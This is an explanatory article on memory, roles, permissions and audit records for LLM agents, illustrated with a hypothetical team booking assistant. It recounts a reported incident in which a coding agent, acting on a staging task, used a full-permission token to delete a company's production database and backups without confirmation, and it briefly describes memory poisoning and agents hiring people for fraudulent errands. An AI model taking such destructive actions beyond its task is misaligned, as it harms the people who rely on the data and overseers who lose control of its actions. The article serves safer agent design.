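# Memory, Roles and Audit Records for LLM-Based Agents, from Software to Physical Equipment

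## What agent memory, roles and action records are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. An LLM agent is an LLM placed in software that carries out some of its outputs as actions (a search, a payment, a command to a machine) and returns the results to it. An agent's memory is the information it keeps from one session to the next, which its designers must choose when a job lasts for weeks. If several agents share the job, the designers must also divide the work and permissions among them, and each agent's share is its role. An action record lists what an agent did, for people who need to know later.

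An imaginary assistant reserves meeting rooms, buys train tickets and books hotels for a team of nine. It has access to the shared calendar, a travel site and a company card. On 2 March Lena, who runs the team, writes that for the Vienna trip it may book hotels up to €150 a night without asking her. On 5 March Tomas mentions that he uses a wheelchair and needs step-free rooms. Both facts will matter in later weeks, and nobody wants to type them again.

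### The model, the harness and the environment

The model inside that assistant can only produce text, some of which is a request in a fixed format, such as "reserve room 4, Thursday, 10:00". The software around it, the harness, assembles the model's input, holds its memory, runs its tools and enforces its limits. A tool is a function that the harness can run at the model's request. The environment is whatever the tools act on, which here includes the calendar, the travel site and, indirectly, the hotel.

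The preprint review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats memory, roles and action records, together with the person or institution that delegates the work, as the smallest unit to which a result can belong. It distinguishes the delegator from the people affected by the agent's actions. For example, a colleague from another team who loses a meeting room to the assistant didn't delegate anything to it, so they need another way to complain.

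The division matters in practice. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave the model commands and feedback suited to it. The original SWE-agent study argued that such interface choices materially affect what an agent does. A model's score in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs, and the booking assistant could run the same way:

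1. The harness combines its instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's message into one input, the prompt.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The turn ends when the model produces a reply instead of another tool call.

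Suppose Tomas asks for a room for six on Thursday. The model first outputs a request to list the free rooms, then a request to reserve one of them, and then a message to Tomas. This is the old cycle of observing, deciding and acting. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering post from Claude's developer Anthropic, likewise defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

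The model does not change from one call to the next. Codex maintains continuity by sending the conversation so far with every request, so the prompt keeps growing. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for one model call, counting input and output together. A single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter substitute.

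A larger context window only delays the problem. Anthropic reports that models recall information from their context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others. Compaction can also lose details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that handles 50 exchanges a day. After a week, the history of 350 exchanges has been summarised at least three times. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round of summarising but be gone by the third. Tomas's remark about step-free rooms, made once and in passing, could be lost in the same way.

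### Persistent memory and persistent state

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast LLMs with the expert systems of the 1980s, in which an engineer used an explicit "tell" operation to add a fact to the knowledge base, where it stayed for every later query. A fact in an LLM's prompt has an effect only while it is in the prompt. The alternative, retraining the model, is costly and alters much more than one fact. So the harness has to keep the information outside the model and put it back into the prompt when needed. Information kept this way for use in a later session is the agent's persistent memory.

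Du writes the arrangement as two equations, given here with the operations spelled out:

aₜ = π(xₜ, read(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = update(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x and has goals g. The policy π, which is mostly the model, produces an action a from the input, the goals and whatever the harness reads from the memory M. The environment returns feedback o, and perhaps a reward signal r, and the harness then updates the memory by adding, summarising, merging or deleting entries. Because the memory affects each action, and each action affects what the harness stores next, one bad entry can distort many later steps.

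Du sorts the contents of agent memory into kinds borrowed from psychology. Working memory is whatever is currently in the context window. Episodic memory holds events, such as the screen in room 4 failing on 12 March. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as Tomas needing step-free rooms. Procedural memory holds reusable methods, such as a script for rebooking a cancelled train. Most agents combine at least two of these kinds.

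Persistent state includes more than memory. *Always-On Agents*, a preprint survey (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for everything durable that can shape or authorise a later action. Besides memories, this includes open tasks, permissions, credentials and the conditions that trigger an unprompted action. For example, the authorisation for the company card is persistent state but not a memory, and it affects what the assistant can do next week more than most memories do.

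### Why a memory is not a record

Anthropic runs a hosted service, Managed Agents, that stores the history of a run separately from the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this history, called the session, as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. Engineers can also use the log to reconstruct the whole run afterwards.

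An agent uses its memory to act, while other people use the action record to check what it did, so the two need opposite rules about change. Suppose Lena lowers the hotel limit from €150 to €120 on 20 March. The memory should now contain only €120, because keeping the old figure beside the new one invites mistakes. The record must contain both figures and the time each arrived, because otherwise nobody can work out whether a €140 booking from mid-March broke the rule.

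Real systems don't always separate memory from action records so clearly. In Managed Agents, the harness can also fetch parts of the session log and place them in the model's context window, so the log serves as both memory and record. It is harmless for the agent to read its own log, but if it can also alter the log, it could change the evidence of its actions when it tidies its notes. Designers of records therefore use methods such as hash chains, which make later alterations detectable.

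Even a complete log of calls may show that the assistant booked a hotel but not which stored permission lay behind the booking. Ding and colleagues argue that an auditor can reconstruct this only if the system saved a link from the action to the stored entries at the time. Such a link proves only that an entry was in the prompt, and it is harder to establish whether the entry influenced the output. A log entry reading "booking confirmed" also doesn't prove that the reservation exists. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. They cite τ-bench, a test built on airline and retail service tasks, which checks the final state of the database. Lena's team could do the equivalent by confirming the reservation with the hotel.

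### Roles

The team could also split the assistant in two, with one agent to search for hotels and another to pay for them. A role in this sense is a defined share of the work, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. According to Bădică and colleagues, developers commonly begin with a profile, a written description of the agent's job and manner that goes into its prompt. A profile alone does not set permissions, so a "searcher" agent with access to the card could still pay for a hotel.

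Zhu and Cai observe that copies of one model under different role names tend to share their errors, and that a critic does not provide an external check if it is given the same misleading context as the agent it reviews. They find the case for using several agents strongest when the agents really differ, for example in their permissions, their sensors or the institutions that own them.

Roles also affect memory and records. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a subordinate agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which the lead agent acts on. If the system logs only the lead agent, nobody can later find out what the summary left out.

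### Where the ideas come from

The psychologist Endel Tulving separated memory for events from memory for facts in 1972. Cognitive architectures, which are programs that model the whole mind, built such distinctions into software. Soar keeps separate stores for events, facts and procedures, while ACT-R gives facts an activation that decays over time and selects its rules by their expected usefulness. Ding and colleagues note that LLM agents use the same terms but don't enforce the distinctions. Soar's program kept facts and procedures separate, whereas an LLM agent often stores both as text in the same place, with a tag to tell them apart. Roles have a long history in research on multi-agent systems, where platforms such as JADE and Jason ran agents with explicitly programmed behaviour, and formal languages were meant to prevent the misunderstandings that natural language allows. Action records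 descend from the audit trails of conventional computing. In 1985, the United States Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria required systems above a certain security class to log access to protected data and guard that log against modification.

### Six things that go by the name of persistence

People call an agent "persistent" for quite different reasons. Zhu and Cai separate six, which the booking assistant could have in any combination.

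| What lasts | In the booking assistant | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | The chat in which Tomas asks for a room | Closing the chat |
| A resumable task | A hotel purchase that waits over the weekend for Lena's approval | Completing or cancelling it |
| Stored experience | A note that a hotel once lost a reservation | Deleting the note and every summary made from it |
| A learned skill | A saved script for rebooking trains | Withdrawing the script |
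| A lasting permission | The card authorisation and the hotel limit | Revocation or an expiry date |
| A changed environment | A paid ticket, a cancelled room | A further action in the world, if one exists |

Evidence for one row does not necessarily apply to another. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of working skills, and the 25 characters in the Generative Agents simulation store experiences and reflect on them. Neither result is evidence about whether an agent should hold a payment card for a year.

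Zhu and Cai distinguish the risk of lasting permission from that of lasting memory. A wrong note can make an action unwise, but a permission that has outlived its purpose keeps the action possible regardless of the notes' quality. For example, deleting everything the assistant has stored about Vienna does not stop the card from working. Zhu and Cai therefore want recurring authority to come with renewal conditions, a means of revocation, a budget limit and audit records.

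### From single episodes to persistent agents

An agent that starts blank each time retains nothing from the past that could affect its behaviour, which allows a simple safety argument. Ding and colleagues put it roughly as follows: if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving well.

Suppose that on 2 March the harness saved Lena's permission as "hotels up to €150: no approval needed" and dropped the words about Vienna. On 7 April a colleague asks in good faith for a hotel in Lyon at €110. The card is valid and the stored rule looks like any other rule in the prompt, so the assistant books without asking Lena. Someone who reviews only that day's session will find nothing wrong, because the mistake was made five weeks earlier. An attacker can exploit the same delay by getting false text into the memory during an ordinary session and leaving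 it there until it is retrieved for a later request.

Ding and colleagues define a persistent agent as one that has an identity that survives restarts, has durable state it can change, and uses that state in later actions. By this definition, an assistant that runs once a day and loads its saved notes is persistent, but one that runs continuously and clears everything between requests is not. Where the state is consequential, they also call for temporal accountability, which means the system should be able to show what information it had, when it had it, why it acted, and how to find and repair whatever a bad entry has affected.

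Ding and colleagues restrict their claim to state that is both retained and consequential. They accept the objection that most of what an agent stores is trivial, but only for state that is truly disposable, such as a wrong seat preference that the person can correct without harm. That distinction seems right, though an entry's type will not always show which kind of state it is. Most lists of preferences would include both "prefers an aisle seat" and "needs a step-free room", and losing the second could leave Tomas unable to enter the building.

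Published work offers uneven help with consequential state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing its use and 27 with any form of rollback (returning the system to an earlier condition). Because the search deliberately favoured work on governance and recovery, the sample is unlikely to exaggerate the shortage of such work, though it does not cover everything published.

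Wiping the agent's memory every night does not fully restore the simple argument either, because the wipe does not erase what is listed in the last row of the table. The next day, the assistant starts with no memory, but the calendar still holds the previous day's bookings and any notes the assistant wrote in them, which it will read as ordinary input. Judging one episode at a time is safe only if the environment resets along with the agent. A test copy of the travel site can be reset after every run, but a real cancellation cannot always be undone, because the hotel may already have given the room to another guest.

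## Judging how closely an agent is tied to the physical world

An agent needs different memory, permissions and records depending on whether it works on a test copy of a travel site, on the real site or at the controls of a machine. Its designers should therefore work out which situation it is in before they write any requirements, but they have no standard measure to help them. Even the term "physical AI" lacks an agreed definition, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a preprint monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The monograph proposes to use the term for systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. An assistant that cancels the wrong hotel room falls outside that definition, even though its mistake may leave a traveller with nowhere to sleep.

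### Authority, persistence and coupling

Zhu and Cai describe an agent's situation along three dimensions. Delegated authority covers which changes the agent may make and who must approve them. It ranges from only making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. Temporal persistence is what outlasts the current exchange. It ranges from a single response, through tasks the agent can pause and resume, to recurring obligations. Environmental coupling is how directly the agent's actions affect things outside it. It ranges from synthetic or resettable environments, through live services with set bounds, to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse.

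A designer can change one of these without changing the other two. Lena could let the booking assistant keep notes for a year but only suggest hotels, which gives it long persistence and little authority. An agent that opens a valve once and then shuts down has almost no persistence, yet it acts directly on a physical plant. Another agent might have administrator rights over a test copy of the travel site that the team wipes every night. Zhu and Cai object to ranking such systems on a single scale of autonomy, because people call an agent "more agentic" when it gets a stronger model, better software, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others. It is also hard to judge an agent's real effects from how its environment looks. A vast generated landscape may run inside a simulator that resets, while one short call to a bank's software can move real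 money.

A designer can set each dimension independently, but the harm depends on all three together. Administrator rights over the test copy, for example, are harmless only because nobody relies on the copy. Zhu and Cai give no units or weights for combining the three dimensions, so the scheme works best as a list of facts to state about an agent.

### Three settings

For most design decisions, three grades of coupling are enough. The division below is a working one and has no standard behind it.

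- **Resettable software** is an environment that its operators can restore completely and that nobody outside depends on, such as the test copy of the travel site or a simulated robot.
- **Live digital services** are systems that other people rely on, such as the real calendar, the travel site and the company card.
- **Physical equipment** is anything that the agent's outputs can move, heat or switch without a person in between. The assistant would enter this setting if the office let it operate the motorised wall between two meeting rooms.

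An agent belongs to the most consequential setting that any of its tools or credentials can reach, whatever its task is called.

The boundaries between these settings are not sharp. Zhu and Cai point out that digital actions are already social, since cancelling a booking or editing a shared document affects someone else. They consider the important step to be the move from state that an evaluator can reset, where the people involved are known, to live state whose consequences spread further. That step falls between the first two settings, well before the agent controls any physical equipment.

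### What changes as coupling increases

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a preprint from a group called Grid Robotics, begins with why coding agents do well. They read and write text directly, automatic tests check their work, training data is plentiful, and engineers can easily copy and reset their environments. All four conditions are weaker for robots, which also face time constraints, actions that cannot be undone and bodies that change with use. Web agents already face milder versions of some of these problems, because websites change, show only part of their state and cannot always be rolled back.

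The most familiar difference is how easily errors can be undone. A coding agent can return to an earlier version of a file, but Zhu and Cai note that restoring a software snapshot has no general physical counterpart. Moving the office's motorised wall back to where it started doesn't repair a chair it has crushed. Live services fall in between. A cancelled hotel booking can sometimes be restored, but not once the room has gone to another guest.

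An agent tied more closely to the physical world also has less time to respond. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the low-level controllers that keep a robot stable update every 1 to 20 milliseconds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per call in one test where it issued robot actions directly. In a different test, it directed a walking robot in simulation and averaged 39.86 seconds per call. A 30-second walk took 250 calls, or about 2.8 hours of waiting, during which the researchers paused the simulator.

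*RT-Safe* (2026), a simulated city-navigation benchmark, keeps the surroundings moving while the agent deliberates, because a real street can't be paused. Its rankings of models changed between paused and real-time conditions, so a good safety result in a paused world is poor evidence of safety in a moving one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that, on the hardest routes, models that took longer to respond collided more often.

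The next factor is how much the agent can observe. A coding agent can read a log or run a test, but a camera does not measure mass, friction or contact force. Vision-language models used to judge whether a robot has succeeded also tend to classify ambiguous images as successes. An agent may miss another user's change or a company policy on a live website, or wear or contamination in a laboratory. The entry "wall closed" in an action record is therefore only as reliable as the sensor used to check the wall.

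Resets also become harder, and even in software they can be incomplete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rewrote an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers, let it accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original text. On a scale for the decisive style, an untouched agent scored 2.0 and the altered one 7.0. The restored agent scored 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point shift (68%) remained. The exact figure is weak evidence because the experiment used only five tasks and a language model as judge, but the shift clearly persisted because the memories had stayed. In a robot trial, the room must be reset as well, and often a person has to put the objects back.

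Finally, mistakes affect different people in each case. A mistake in the test copy wastes some of the team's time. A mistake on the live site can cause colleagues, customers or other travellers to lose money or access. A mistake with the motorised wall can injure a visitor who has no account on any of these systems and has never heard of the assistant.

### Comparing two times

Several of these properties come together in one comparison. An error is recoverable if

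time to detect it + time to decide what to do + time to stop or reverse it < time until the effect is irreversible

The table below applies this to four cases. The figures for the file and the payment are invented but plausible. The two rows about a robot arm assume the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a person 0.3 metres away.

| Error | Time to detect, decide and stop | Time until irreversible | Result |
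|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a file that has a backup | 3 days until someone misses it, plus 1 hour to restore it | 30 days, when the backup expires | Recoverable, except for changes made since the backup |
| Agent sends a payment that the bank holds before release | 4 hours, until someone checks the account | 30 minutes | Too late, and the recipient must agree to return the money |
| Arm moves, and the model must notice and stop it | 2 seconds, plus braking | 0.6 seconds | Too late, because the arm travels 1 metre in 2 seconds |
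| Arm moves, and a local controller checks a sensor every 20 milliseconds | About 0.02 seconds, plus braking | 0.6 seconds | In time, if the sensor works and the brakes are quick |

Two seconds is an optimistic response time for a model. In the 18.56 seconds measured for GPT-6 Astra, an object moving at the same speed would cover more than 9 metres. A faster model is one remedy, but often not the cheapest. Designers can slow the arm instead. At 0.1 metres per second it needs 3 seconds to reach the person, so a model that responds in 2 seconds leaves one second for braking. Designers can also move the stop out of the model and into a controller or an interlock (a mechanism, independent of the model, that prevents a dangerous action or state).

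The left side of the inequality should use a bad case rather than an average one. If the assistant sends a wrong payment on Friday evening, nobody may look at the account until Monday. The last step also needs evidence, because a successful reply to the cancel command does not prove that the machine has stopped. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore distinguishes between a cancellation that the software has requested, one that the robot has accepted, and one that the robot has completed.

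Some errors, such as emailing a passport scan to the wrong hotel, cannot be undone however quickly they are detected. Monitoring cannot help with such actions, so any check has to happen before the assistant acts.

### The deletion of a production database

On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match, and it responded by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. This erased the production data and the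 backups attached to the volume in about nine seconds, and no step required anyone to confirm.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had a token (a software key) with full permissions. The agent's task was in a test environment, but the token gave it access to production. Its credentials therefore placed it among live digital services, although its task alone would have suggested resettable software.

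How long the deletion could be undone depended on how it was requested. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Railway as saying that a volume deletion made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one made by a program through the application programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Railway's API documentation described the deletion as permanent, and a Railway employee pointed another customer to it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread about a deletion eleven days before the PocketOS one.

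PocketOS fared better than the documentation suggested it would, because Railway kept off-site disaster backups. Cooper said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of his contact with Crane, after a disruption that Crane put at 30 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated that text after the deletion, in response to an angry question, so it is not a record of what happened.

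### Whether physicality matters in itself

If the simulated walking robot had fallen over, the researchers could have restarted the simulation. The coding agent stopped a business from working without moving anything. One might conclude that designers should ask what an agent is permitted to do and whether anyone can undo its actions, and should ignore whether it has a body.

Some of the published frameworks lean this way. Zhu and Cai put shared social environments at the same end of their coupling dimension as physical ones, because effects in both are hard to reverse. Tallam offers a rough score for how hard each part of a persistent agent is to govern:

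g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

μ is how fast the part changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how reversible its changes are, and o is how easily people can observe it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The formula has no term for physical equipment. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory scores 0.61 and the agent's written self-description scores 0.02.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents from E.0 to E.5 on two factors, the size of their causal impact and whether they act in a simulated, mediated or physical environment. In a mediated environment, an agent affects the physical world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them. An agent with limited impact in a physical environment gets E.3, the same grade as one with intermediate impact in a mediated environment or one with comprehensive control over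 a simulation. The simulated agent's grade is hard to justify if the simulation's operators can reset it and nobody depends on it. The grading scheme is meant as initial guidance, and a footnote suggests adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would address much of this objection.

The objection is right that a physical action is not always worse than a digital one. An arm that lifts an empty box and puts it down does less harm than a program that deletes three months of reservations. But the objection is wrong to assume that reversibility and authority work the same way everywhere. Engineers can often make software actions reversible, as Railway did within days by adding a 48-hour undo, but they can't reverse a collision.

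An agent's permissions are also a weaker guide to what will happen when it controls a physical machine. The result of deleting a storage volume is fairly predictable, but the result of moving a robot arm depends on the arm's condition, so a command that was safe when someone approved it may not be safe after a month of wear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulation study that disturbed only hardware and setup factors, such as calibration, camera mounting and gripper pads. At the highest severity, the pooled success rate of eight robot-control models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

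An agent's tie to the physical world matters mostly because it tends to bring several problems at once: less time to act, poorer observation, actions that can't be undone and bystanders within reach. Designers should still check for each problem separately, since a slow machine in a locked cabinet may have few of them. If nobody has measured a piece of equipment's properties, it is reasonable to assume it has all of these problems until someone does.

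### Digital actions with physical effects

The PocketOS deletion did affect the physical world, through the car rental counter. TechRound, relaying Crane's account, reports that staff could not match customers who had come to collect cars with their bookings. The staff could see that something was wrong, but they had no way to recover the records. A hotel receptionist with no step-free room left for Tomas would be in the same position. A person between the agent and the physical world is a safeguard only if they have the information, time and means to prevent the harm.

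An agent can also pay someone to act for it. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace whose documentation explains how an agent can search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant and release the payment. A February 2026 preprint they cite examined 303 tasks on the site and attributed 99 of them (32.7%) to automated channels. It found tasks involving credential fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance. The preprint covers one platform at one moment, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that agents can hire people this way.

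An agent with a company card and no connection to any machine could use such a site to pay someone to open a door or move a package. It would still belong among live digital services, because a person decides whether to do the errand. However, that person may see only a harmless part of the plan, and refunding the fee would not undo the errand. Designers should therefore judge reversibility and exposure for both the errand and the payment.

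## Choosing what the agent remembers and how

When the booking assistant picks a hotel, its prompt should include Tomas's need for a step-free room and the current price limit, but not last month's jokes about the coffee machine. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from a long context window and from a search tool, which people often confuse with it. An agent can have both and still lack a reliable memory, because some part of the system must also decide what to store and when to correct or delete it.

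### Writing, managing and reading

Du's equations for memory describe a loop in which the system writes, manages and reads entries. When Lena's message about hotels in Vienna arrives, the harness can save it word for word or have a model extract a short entry. If the entry keeps the date, Lena's name and the words "Vienna trip", the assistant is less likely to apply her permission to Lyon. Short entries take less computation to search and read, but they can lose details, as a compacted conversation can, and Ding and colleagues warn that a summary with such gaps may still do well on tests of average recall. For any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions, Du advises keeping the raw records in an outside store as well.

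Managing memory means comparing new entries with old ones, then merging, revising or dropping some. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The system could merge these events into the single fact that the user prefers day before month. This rarely happens by itself, so developers have to write rules for it or have a model summarise the store at intervals. Du considers both methods fragile. Dropping entries matters too. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents performed worse because errors spread through a store that only grew.

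To read from the store, the harness turns the current situation into a query, searches, and copies the best matches into the prompt. The user's words often make a poor query. If Tomas writes "same place as last time", nothing in his message resembles a hotel name. The harness can have a model rewrite the request as "Tomas's most recent hotel booking", or send several queries and combine the results.

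The designer also has to choose whether to manage memory with fixed rules, let the model manage it through tool calls, or train the model for the job. Fixed rules, such as deleting entries after 90 days, are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't account for what an entry contains.

### Events, facts, preferences and procedures

The right way to revise an entry depends on what kind of entry it is.

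| Kind | In the booking assistant | When new information arrives | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A hotel lost Tomas's reservation on 9 March | Keep the entry and add the new event | Hundreds of events bury the one that matters |
| Fact | Tomas needs step-free rooms | Replace the old fact and note the date of the change | The old fact still turns up in searches |
| Preference | Tomas likes aisle seats | Let an explicit request override a guess from past behaviour | The preference fills in a booking form without anyone noticing |
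| Procedure | A script for rebooking a cancelled train | Test the script again when the travel site changes | The agent repeats it where it no longer fits |

The table omits Lena's hotel limit because it is a permission, which software outside the model should enforce. A robot would also have to remember places and objects, and agents working together would have to share some entries.

Procedures usually need the most processing. Luo and colleagues describe three levels: raw logs of what the agent did, critiques of single runs, and general rules drawn from many similar runs. They report that agents tend to copy their earlier successes closely. A log of one successful rebooking could therefore mislead the assistant when the next cancellation differs slightly, which is a reason to store the general rule.

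### Files and searchable stores

A plain text file is the simplest memory. The harness copies it into the prompt at the start of each session, and the agent edits it with ordinary file tools. Lena can open the file, see a wrong line and correct it. Du notes that text kept in the prompt is fully transparent and needs no extra infrastructure, but the context window limits its size. Every line also uses tokens on every model call, even when it is irrelevant to the task. For a team of nine with a few dozen lasting facts, a file may be enough, but it would not hold every message and booking for a year.

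For a history of that size, the harness can keep separate entries and search them:

1. It splits the history into entries, such as one per message or one per booking.
2. It indexes each entry by its words, or by an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a request arrives, it compares the query with the entries and ranks them.
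4. It copies the top few into the prompt.

Keyword search, often with a ranking formula called BM25, finds exact strings such as a booking reference well. Embedding search can connect "wheelchair" with "step-free". With either method, storing single sentences allows precise matches but breaks up a chain of reasoning, while storing whole sessions keeps the chain together but surrounds it with irrelevant text. Du points out that an embedding index can find the most similar entry but not the cause of an event.

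Several systems from 2025 add memory management to this base. Mem0 extracts facts as a conversation proceeds and removes duplicates, according to *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026). A-Mem writes structured notes, links related ones and later updates the linked notes, according to *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026).

### The Generative Agents retrieval score

Similarity alone is a poor guide to which entry the agent needs, because an outdated fact often matches a question as well as the current one does. Generative Agents, the 2023 simulation of a small town, therefore ranked its characters' memories by three properties. Each observation had a time stamp, an importance score and an embedding. The ranking can be written as a weighted sum:

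score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency falls as an entry ages, and relevance measures how closely its embedding matches the query's. Suppose the assistant needs the hotel limit in late March, all three weights are 1, and each property runs from 0 to 1. The values below are invented.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: "Hotels up to €150 a night, no need to ask me" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
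| 20 March: "Make that €120 from now on" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The old limit ranks first. The correction scores lower on importance and relevance because it is short and doesn't mention hotels. If the harness retrieves only the top entry, the assistant will use €150. If it retrieves both, the assistant still needs the dates to know which one applies.

The designers could give recency more weight. Any weight above about 1.14 reverses the order, and at 1.2 the correction scores 2.08 against 2.04. But the same change lowers the ranking of Tomas's remark about his wheelchair, which is almost as old as the €150 limit and still true. Weighting by age can't distinguish an outdated entry from an old one that still holds, so the system has to make that distinction when it manages the store, by marking the €150 entry as replaced when the correction arrives.

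### Graphs with dated facts

A knowledge graph stores people and things as points and the relations between them as labelled links. Zep, a memory system from 2025, adds time stamps to its graph. With time stamps, a graph could record Lena's hotel limit as €150 from 2 March to 20 March and €120 after that, so the agent could look up both the current limit and earlier ones in one store. A graph also helps with questions that need several steps, such as which hotels used by the Vienna travellers have step-free rooms.

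The drawback is the computation needed to build the graph, because a model has to extract the relations from every message. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, measured this in a comparison of 11 memory methods. They kept the rest of the harness the same and tested three open models on four benchmarks. The main comparison included another graph method, LightRAG, but not Zep.

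With the model Qwen3-32B, the graph scored 0.63 on questions about long chat histories, compared with 0.55 for embedding search and 0.50 for keyword search. A second language model graded the answers. The graph averaged 194 seconds per question, while keyword search averaged 7. Most of the graph's time went into building the store, so a team that asks thousands of questions about a history that no longer changes would spend less time per question than one whose history changes every hour.

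### Paging and trained memory operations

MemGPT, also from 2023, borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window corresponds to the fast memory, while a searchable database of past conversation and an archive with an embedding index correspond to the disk. The model itself moves information between them by calling tools, such as one that adds a fact to the part of memory that stays in the prompt and another that searches the archive. MemoryOS, a later system, divides its store into short-term, mid-term and long-term tiers.

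Paging lets an agent search again with different words when the first attempt fails, but the agent searches only if the model detects that something is missing. If nothing in the prompt suggests that Tomas has access needs, the assistant may book a room without searching for them. Du adds that results depend on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the developers describe the tools.

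Developers can also train the model to manage its memory. Agentic Memory, a 2026 system that Du describes, teaches a model when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. The model learned, without a written rule, to summarise before its context window was full. *CMI-Mem* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train memory management. The training is expensive, and trained behaviour is probably harder for Lena to inspect than a written rule.

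In these systems the stored entries are outside the model, where people can read and delete them. Han and colleagues rate storing information in the model's weights instead as the weakest design for auditing and deletion. It also did badly at recall in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where a version with small trained add-ons to the weights scored 0.25 to 0.29 on long chat histories. On simulated household tasks, however, the same method raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 22.4% without memory to 29.9%. The smaller Qwen3-8B got worse, so this is weak evidence that weights store habits better than facts.

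### Tests of recall

Most published memory scores come from two tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which made up 62% of benchmark uses in Huang and colleagues' survey of 52 memory systems. Both test how well a system answers questions about a long chat history. LoCoMo has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, which *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) sorts by the ability they test: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, or declining to answer. In the common version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history.

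Leading systems now score so high on these tests that their scores barely distinguish them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo. The system's own developers reported these figures and compared them with scores reported by other developers. The LoCoMo figure covers 1,540 questions in four of the five categories. The missing category is probably the unanswerable questions, where the right response is that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. These questions test for errors such as inventing a dietary requirement for Tomas.

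Scores are also hard to compare between papers. *Agent Zero Memory* lists Zep at 75.1% on LoCoMo, while *Remember Before You're Asked* gives Zep single-digit scores on the same test with GPT-4.1 answering the questions. The two papers use different measures, but a gap that wide suggests that much depends on the set-up. *MemMachine* (2026) takes most of its rivals' scores from published reports, although it reran Mem0 with the same model as its own system.

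*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced a broader test called MemoryAgentBench. It gives the agent the history piece by piece, as in a real conversation, and covers four abilities: finding the right passage, learning a new task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and discarding outdated facts. To test whether it discards outdated facts, the agent is given pairs of contradictory facts and told to trust the later one. Some questions require a single fact, while others require combining several, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

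Lena's lowered hotel limit poses the same kind of problem, and current methods handle it poorly. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, no method scored above 0.55 on outdated facts with any of the three models. The scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-32B with the full history in its prompt improved from 0.27 to 0.48 when the history grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. The longer history no longer fitted into the context window, so the harness cut off the oldest part, including many outdated facts.

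### Tests of action that depends on memory

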